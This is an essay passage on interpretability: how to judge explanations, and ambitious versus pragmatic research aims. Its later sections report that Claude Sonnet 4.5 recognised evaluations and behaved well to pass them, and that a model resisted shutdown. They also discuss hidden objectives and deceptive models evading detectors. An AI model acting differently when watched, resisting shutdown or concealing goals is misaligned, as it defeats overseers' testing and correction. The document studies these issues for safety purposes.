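A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with the main point but thought the title was too strong. Size matters as well as labels. A person could probably work out what a three-line program does even if its variable names were meaningless. Similarly, a system that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, although at a trillion parameters versus a quadrillion, neither is interpretable.

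### Explaining by leaving things out

Many good explanations in science would make poor replacements. The usual formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *L* is its length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula explains why a longer pendulum swings more slowly and why the weight at the end makes no difference. It also ignores air resistance and assumes that the swings are tiny. If a clock's pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, its real period is about 0.19 per cent longer than the formula predicts. A clock that used the formula in place of the pendulum would gain almost three minutes a day. A strict substitution test would reject the formula, but few people would say that it gives no understanding of pendulums.

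Philosophers disagree about whether more detail would improve such an explanation. Critics have accused mechanists of believing that it always does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out.

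The more careful mechanist position is that an explanation improves when it includes more of the relevant details. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained. To explain why a model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" instead of "baseball", we need to know how it uses the name. To explain why it says "basketball" instead of "quickly", we need to know how it recognises that a noun should come next. Critics reply that mechanists still have to say what makes a detail relevant to a particular contrast. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they choose a measure. If they measure the difference between a model's scores for two names, for example, they treat as irrelevant anything that raises both scores by the same amount.

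Leaving out a detail can also make an explanation say more. Compare two claims about a model that checks brackets:

- If a sequence starts with a closing bracket, the model rejects it.
- If a sequence starts with a closing bracket and has 12 brackets, the model rejects it.

The shorter claim implies the longer one and also covers sequences of every other length. It says more because it treats length as irrelevant.

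Substitution is well suited to testing this kind of omission. If length is irrelevant, for example, the model's performance should stay the same when causal scrubbing swaps in activations from sequences of other lengths. But the pendulum formula also falsely assumes that the swings are tiny, and an explanation with a false assumption will always cause some error when it replaces what it describes. Idealised explanations are therefore a good argument against demanding a perfect match, but not against using substitution at all. Researchers can allow some error, though how much depends on what the explanation is for.

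### Answering "what if" questions

Another approach defines understanding by what a person can do with an explanation. The philosopher James Woodward argues that an explanation should let us answer questions about what would happen if things were different. On a closely related view, a person understands a system to the extent that she can answer such questions. Williams and colleagues similarly say that a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they help people intervene, because knowing which parts are responsible for something helps people see how to change it.

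People can often answer "what if" questions about a system without being able to rebuild its parts. A cardiologist can predict what a leaking valve will do to the heart, diagnose the leak from its sound and know how a repair would help, although she could not make a living valve. Similarly, Gao and colleagues predicted that a sparse model would close too few brackets after a very long nested list, without writing a replacement for the circuit.

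This account also needs restrictions. The person must be able to work out what a change would do from what she knows, without just running the system. Anyone with a computer can find out what would happen if a weight were halved by halving it and running the network. Jonas and Kording could do the same with transistors in their simulated microprocessor, but this did not give them an explanation of the chip. The person must also be able to answer a reasonable range of questions, since one correct prediction could be luck. There is no obvious point at which the range becomes wide enough, so understanding in this sense comes in degrees.

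Researchers use a substitution test to answer one question on many inputs: what would the model do if this part computed only what their account describes? Using many inputs makes it harder for them to pick only the cases where their account does well. But the test leaves out questions that may matter more to someone who wants to repair the model, such as what would happen if the part received an unusual input or if another part stopped working. A person could answer some of those questions correctly even if her account was too rough to replace the part.

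### Understanding the training instead of the result

It may also be possible to understand a network without explaining its trained parts. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. The code, the data and the rule for changing the weights may be much easier to understand than the weights. Some neuroscientists conjecture the same about brains, and suggest studying how brains learn and develop instead of describing every resulting connection.

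Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, have since argued that a theory of this kind is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Its starting point is the rule that updates the weights θ at each training step:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers know this rule exactly and can measure everything it changes. According to Simon and colleagues, the difficulty is that the rule interacts with the network's design and the data in complex ways that are hard to predict.

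They point to simplified cases that mathematicians can solve completely, including networks without any nonlinear steps. In a very small example, a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and the right answer is *s* times the input. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the inputs have an average square of 1, and the two weights start out small and equal. With very small training steps, the product *u* = *ab* then changes at the rate

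d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

Learning is slow at first because *u* is small, then speeds up, and levels off as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at 0.001, it takes about 3.5 units of time to reach half of *s* when *s* is 1, but only about 1.9 when *s* is 2, so the network learns the stronger relationship sooner. This explains the course of training in a way that inspecting the final weights could not, and it doesn't require replacing any part of the network.

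The equation can predict when a network will learn a relationship, but in a larger network it would not identify the neurons that come to represent it. The short program also leaves out most of what the network learns, because the same 100 lines could produce a network that recognises birds or one that recognises tumours, depending on the training images. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet found a simple description of data.

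They also don't expect their theory to describe everything. They compare a complete description to a map as large as the world, and are willing to give up detail for insight. In their view, learning mechanics should be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. An auditor would need mechanistic interpretability to find out why one model refused one request, but learning mechanics might explain more about why models trained in a certain way tend to develop certain abilities.

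### Where recent accounts put substitution

None of the recent philosophical proposals for interpretability makes replacement the definition of understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a valid mechanistic explanation by four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, and not about the software that chooses words from its predictions or gives it tools.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
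- It describes a chain of causes from beginning to end, without gaps.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They judge an explanation by how closely the activations it implies match the model's own activations at every layer. This is a form of mechanistic faithfulness, so matching outputs is not enough. They use substitution only as evidence. They consider the explanation of modular addition a likely success, and note that some other explanations match less well at each layer and noticeably change the model's performance when substituted for part of it.

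Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that each network has a single ideal explanation for a given set of inputs. They argue that an account that correctly predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to this ideal, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. The XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied is a problem for this argument, because so many rival interpretations fit the network that a good fit is hardly miraculous. But XOR has so few possible inputs that it leaves little room for the new predictions the argument relies on. The argument may be more convincing for an account that keeps making correct predictions about a larger network.

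In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. These include accuracy, unification (covering many different observations with one account) and the use of general laws. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. A fruitful explanation predicts things that its author had not yet observed. An explanation is hard to vary if none of its details could easily be changed to fit whatever happens.

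They illustrate the last virtue with a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter, who visits the underworld once a year. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at the same time. But one could change the characters or their motives without affecting the prediction. In the modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be altered so freely, and it also explains why the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a score:

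score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

In this framework, a substitution test measures accuracy. Running a model on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, for example, shows how well the features fit, but not whether the account is simple, fruitful or hard to vary. Some of these features have little effect on the model's behaviour, so researchers could change them freely. Repeated substitutions could help to find them. If researchers alter one detail of a substitute and the model performs just as well, the explanation did not need that detail. Simplicity is harder to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several measures that can rank explanations differently, and they regard the right choice for interpretability as an open question.

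Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct explanation. A nerve cell firing, for example, can count as one simple activity at one level but have its own mechanism at a lower level, such as channels opening and closing. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different divisions may suit different goals. They treat swapping activations as one of many ways to learn about mechanisms from behaviour, alongside studying unusual cases and how a model's performance breaks down. Their pluralism works well for accounts at different levels, but it helps less when two accounts at the same level contradict each other, as many of the XOR interpretations do.

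Hu and colleagues come closest to saying when researchers should intervene. They want researchers first to consider how much a result depends on the measurement method, and to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. Researchers can then intervene to find out whether the model uses the information a part contains, to distinguish between rival accounts of what the part does, and to work out how several parts depend on each other.

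An experiment on mice illustrates the last use. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity independently, or the two might support each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Without building a replacement for either side, the researchers found evidence that each can maintain this activity and help restore it in the other.

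Hu and colleagues do not require a human-readable stand-in at any stage, although writing one would be a good way to state exactly what a part is supposed to do. They also recommend checking which aspects of an explanation stay the same across conditions. In language models, researchers have found algorithms that remain fairly consistent during training while the components that carry them out change. A stand-in for one attention head could stop working as training continues, even though the description of the algorithm remains correct.

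## How complete must an explanation be for a given purpose?

Philosophers allow explanations to leave things out, but interpretability researchers disagree about how much they can leave out. Their answers affect which research they think is worth doing. Some want to understand networks fully. Others think an explanation only has to be good enough for a particular job, and that most jobs need much less than full understanding.

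### Why aim for full understanding?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founding figures of interpretability, once hoped that people would understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. According to a podcast summary by Robert Wiblin, Nanda now considers this hope "probably dead". Leo Gao disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he gives two reasons to keep trying and argues that the field can measure its progress.

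Gao's first reason is debugging. A programmer can look for a mistake by printing a few values at a time, but she learns little from each experiment, and the results can be misleading. With a debugger, she can inspect the program as it runs and may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims may act just like one that does.

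The second reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Knowing why makes the method more likely to carry over to new systems, or may at least let developers see that it is about to fail.

Gao points out that existing methods score far below full marks on the strictest tests. He compares the indirect-object circuit from 2022, whose attention heads have 64 channels each and 1,664 in total, with circuits in OpenAI's sparse models, where about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity. He admits that the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained these models to be interpretable, and that randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. His next goal is an interpretable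 model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that it is worth attempting because the benefits would be large if it succeeded. His debugging argument doesn't quite support such an ambitious goal. A debugger lets a programmer inspect any part of a program, but she can usually fix a mistake without understanding all the other parts.

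### An objection in three steps

One commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" would let a person do, and considered three answers:

1. She could answer any question about the AI system without relying on another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable, because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it.
2. She could answer any single question if she had enough time to look up the relevant details. But to be certain of her answer, she would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the system makes it wrong, so she would need all the detail again.
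3. She could give up certainty and rely on heuristic arguments that are still much more robust than anything the pragmatic approach offers. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. It is also unclear why anyone should still call this goal ambitious instead of pragmatic.

The commenter likes most of the research that Gao describes and wants it to continue, so the two may not disagree much about what to do.

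The second step is convincing only if the person needs certainty. The third shows that researchers who take either approach can accept the same kind of evidence, but they could still choose different research. Gao would value a method that does better on a strict substitution test even if nobody has a use for it yet, while a pragmatic researcher would first ask what it helps people do.

Another commenter argued that the ambitious approach may offer more in the long run. If developers keep changing a model until a simple deception detector no longer reacts, they may end up with a model whose deception the detector misses. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could help them correct the cause of the deception. The commenter thinks the research might eventually succeed, partly because AI could do much of the work, but calls it promising only in the sense that ten years of effort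 could produce results.

A third commenter, a mathematician, asked whether a model might have a good explanation for each small region of its possible inputs but no single explanation for all of them. If so, people could still explain individual outputs, but they could rule out a behavior only in the regions they had covered.

### The pragmatic programme

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. To choose a project, the team now starts with an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal that researchers can attempt on current models. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if these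 fail. The team avoids aims that would require complete or precise explanations.

The team changed its approach partly because of its work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. It made the reconstructions more accurate for a given number of active features, but could not tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers based on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody had been looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about a person. The team decided that this use did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

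The team still considers ambitious research a reasonable bet, but wants to judge it by results on tasks instead of approximation error. This is its main disagreement with Gao, who wants researchers to value rigour even when a result looks no more useful than earlier ones. Task results can also be misleading. The team's example is a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically.

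In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers critics who doubt the value of interpretability in general. Some think large networks are too complex to explain, but Potts replies that people designed these closed, deterministic systems, so researchers should have an easier task than biologists do. He answers those who see no practical benefits that the discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for another type of language model.

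Potts concedes, however, that interpretability has not come close to achieving its goal on safety. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

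The better approach therefore depends partly on the job. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a different standard for each of three jobs. To fix a known problem, researchers need claims that an experiment could prove wrong. To detect faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer, they need findings they can reproduce under different conditions. To anticipate new problems, they need claims that predict behaviour. How much of the model an explanation has to cover also varies with the job, but these standards don't specify it.

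### Finding a cause

To find a cause of an output, researchers only have to identify something that made a difference to it. They can leave the rest of the computation unexplained.

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this direction and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple method.

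Tests that ignored the model's internals found misbehaviour 0 per cent of the time, so the intervention revealed something they had missed. The researchers did not need to know how Sonnet recognises a test or how it then decides what to do, but they had to rule out that the subtraction had simply disrupted the model, which the DeepMind team calls a core difficulty. One way to check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If these also produced misbehaviour 8 per cent of the time, the experiment would not show that awareness of being tested was the cause. The result also doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness.

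Changing the prompt may be enough to explain a single puzzling output. When the DeepMind team studied a model that resisted being shut down, it looked for the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour. Methods that examine the model's internals are useful when no such change is available. For example, it is hard to write a test so realistic that a capable model can't recognise it as a test.

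### Monitoring for a known property

A monitor doesn't have to explain anything, as long as its signal reliably tracks the property it is meant to detect. Its error rates matter more than its readability. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the others. It finds 95 deceptive conversations and raises 9,999 false alarms. The detector could still be useful if a more thorough check then sorts the flagged conversations, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for accusing a model of deception.

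A monitor can also track the wrong property without anyone noticing. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model use the masculine form in Spanish. It could respond to doctors, which might be evidence of bias, or to men, which would be harmless. The training data can't distinguish the two, so the researchers need new sentences, such as ones about a male nurse or a female doctor.

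In Lampinen and colleagues' 2026 study, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong after a conversation on the subject, and a monitor based on the "factual" direction would have favoured the wrong answers. Anyone who marked the answers would have noticed the problem without examining the model's internals. But marking requires knowing the right answers, and people may want a monitor for questions they can't answer themselves.

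To trust a monitor, people need to test it on the full range of situations in which they will use it, but they don't need to know how the model computes the property that the monitor detects.

### Discovering a hidden objective

An auditor looking for a model's unknown objective can't train a detector for it in advance, so she needs a method that produces hypotheses she hadn't thought of. The method can miss most of the model's computation and produce many wrong hypotheses, as long as she can check each one.

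Researchers practise this by training a model to have a secret objective and asking others to find it. In the 2025 version that Barez and colleagues describe, several teams investigated the same model with different techniques, and the organisers could compare their success because they knew the objective. In Anthropic's automated version from 2026, described earlier, descriptions from a natural language autoencoder raised the auditor's success rate from under 3 per cent to at least 12 per cent.

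A method that succeeds 12 per cent of the time has about a 72 per cent chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of finding the objective at least once in ten independent attempts. In practice, the attempts may not be independent, because an auditor may miss the same clue every time. She also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, perhaps by predicting what the model will do in a new situation where the objective would affect its behaviour.

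Other tools compare less favorably with methods that ignore a model's internals. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation oracles, language models trained to explain another model's activations, gave automated auditors no clear advantage. An auditor that only questions the model and studies its answers can therefore be competitive. Even Anthropic's better result is weak evidence about objectives that arise in ordinary training, which may leave different traces from those researchers deliberately introduce.

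### Showing that something is absent

A single confirmed example proves that a model has a deceptive mechanism. To prove that it has none, an auditor must rule out every place and every form in which one could exist. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the mechanism exists, and her search would find an existing one with probability *c*. If she finds nothing, the remaining probability is

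*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If *p* is 10 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, her search lowers the probability only to 7.2 per cent. If *c* is 90 per cent, it falls to 1.1 per cent, and if *c* is 99 per cent, to 0.11 per cent.

She can't set *c* to the fraction of the model she has examined. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that cause deception, and concludes that the model is safer. But features with harmless descriptions can also contribute to deception. An auditor who searches a replacement model may also miss mechanisms that the original uses and the replacement lacks.

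In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online dialogue, one participant suggests that an explanation must recover about 99 per cent of a large model's performance, measured from a baseline that predicts words only by how common they are. The participant roughly estimates that replacing GPT-4 with an explanation that recovers less than 98 per cent would make it no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90 per cent might therefore cover only abilities that a weaker and less worrying model also has.

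The other participant replies that the important differences between the two models may be concentrated in a few places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Researchers could then explain those places without explaining 99 per cent of everything. But this participant thinks that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require explaining something like 99.9 per cent.

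An explanation that recovers even 99.9 per cent of a model's performance would not be enough to rule out a dangerous mechanism that is rarely active. If omitting the mechanism raises the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is too little to detect in practice. The percentage of performance recovered can help judge whether an explanation covers a model's common abilities, but it can't show that a rare mechanism is absent.

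Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. If a model passes 300 independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail less than about 1 per cent of such tests. But this bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the tests. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 per cent suggested that misaligned behaviour was absent, but the score was misleading because the model recognised the tests.

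Mechanistic estimates could in principle cover failures too rare to show up in tests. The Alignment Research Center has estimated such rare events in random, untrained networks, but nobody has a comparable result for a language model.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, which doesn't require examining the model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others, who filtered material about biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to teach the models this material. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of it. This is better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a refusal to answer, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. But a model with a search tool could look up the missing information. Filtering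 also works only if developers know which texts to remove, and they may not know which ones would lead to a hidden objective.

Barez and colleagues recommend the ambitious approach to anyone who mainly wants to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour, but they note that most of its results come from small, controlled settings. For now, they advise researchers to limit claims of absence to what they searched. For example, researchers could say they found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, which is much weaker than saying the model has none.

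### Which evidence supports which claim

Barez and colleagues also propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability results:

- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of intervening on it.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- **Stability:** whether the finding stays the same after changes that should not matter, such as rewording the prompt or repeating the analysis with a different random seed.
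- **Causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it.
- **Human interpretability:** whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

They set priorities for each type of method, such as sparse autoencoders or probes. The same dimensions can be matched to the four purposes above:

| Claim | Most important evidence | What can remain unknown |
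|---|---|---|
| This contributed to the output | Attribution faithfulness and causal validity for this output | Most of the computation |
| This signal tracks a known property | Stability across all the situations where people will use it, and measured error rates | How the model computes the property |
| The model has this hidden objective | Causal validity, and correct predictions in new situations | Everything unrelated to the objective |
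| The model has no such mechanism | Completeness, supported by the other four | Only what could not contain or support the mechanism |

Barez and colleagues say that a strong method should do well on all five dimensions. That standard seems too demanding for a monitor, which can work well even if nobody can interpret it. It is reasonable for claims that a network lacks a mechanism, because an unstable or unfaithful method may miss the mechanism even in the parts of the network it covers.

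The scores also depend on what researchers choose to measure. For a part *S* and a behaviour *B*, specificity is

specificity = |effect of *S* on *B*| / Σ |effect of *S* on each behaviour tested|

If switching off a part lowers performance by 0.6 on the target behaviour and by 0.1 on each of two others, the part's specificity is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 per cent. If the researchers test only the target behaviour, the specificity is automatically 100 per cent.

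Human interpretability depends on who will use the explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recommends checking whether explanations match the concepts that experts already use, such as the clinical scoring systems familiar to doctors. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring practical benefit directly:

debugging utility = *P*(error fixed with the explanation) − *P*(error fixed without it)

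If engineers fix 50 per cent of errors without an explanation and 60 per cent with it, the utility is 0.1. This measure includes the comparison the DeepMind team asks for. An explanation can score well on it while leaving most of the model unexplained.

Completeness is harder to measure. One proposed metric, behavioural coverage, is the share of prompts on which switching off the identified circuit changes performance by at least a chosen amount. A circuit could have 100 per cent coverage even if other parts also contribute to every answer, because the metric shows only that the circuit always matters. It also covers only the prompts tested. To claim that something is absent from the network, researchers would also have to examine the parts outside the circuit and state which inputs the claim covers.
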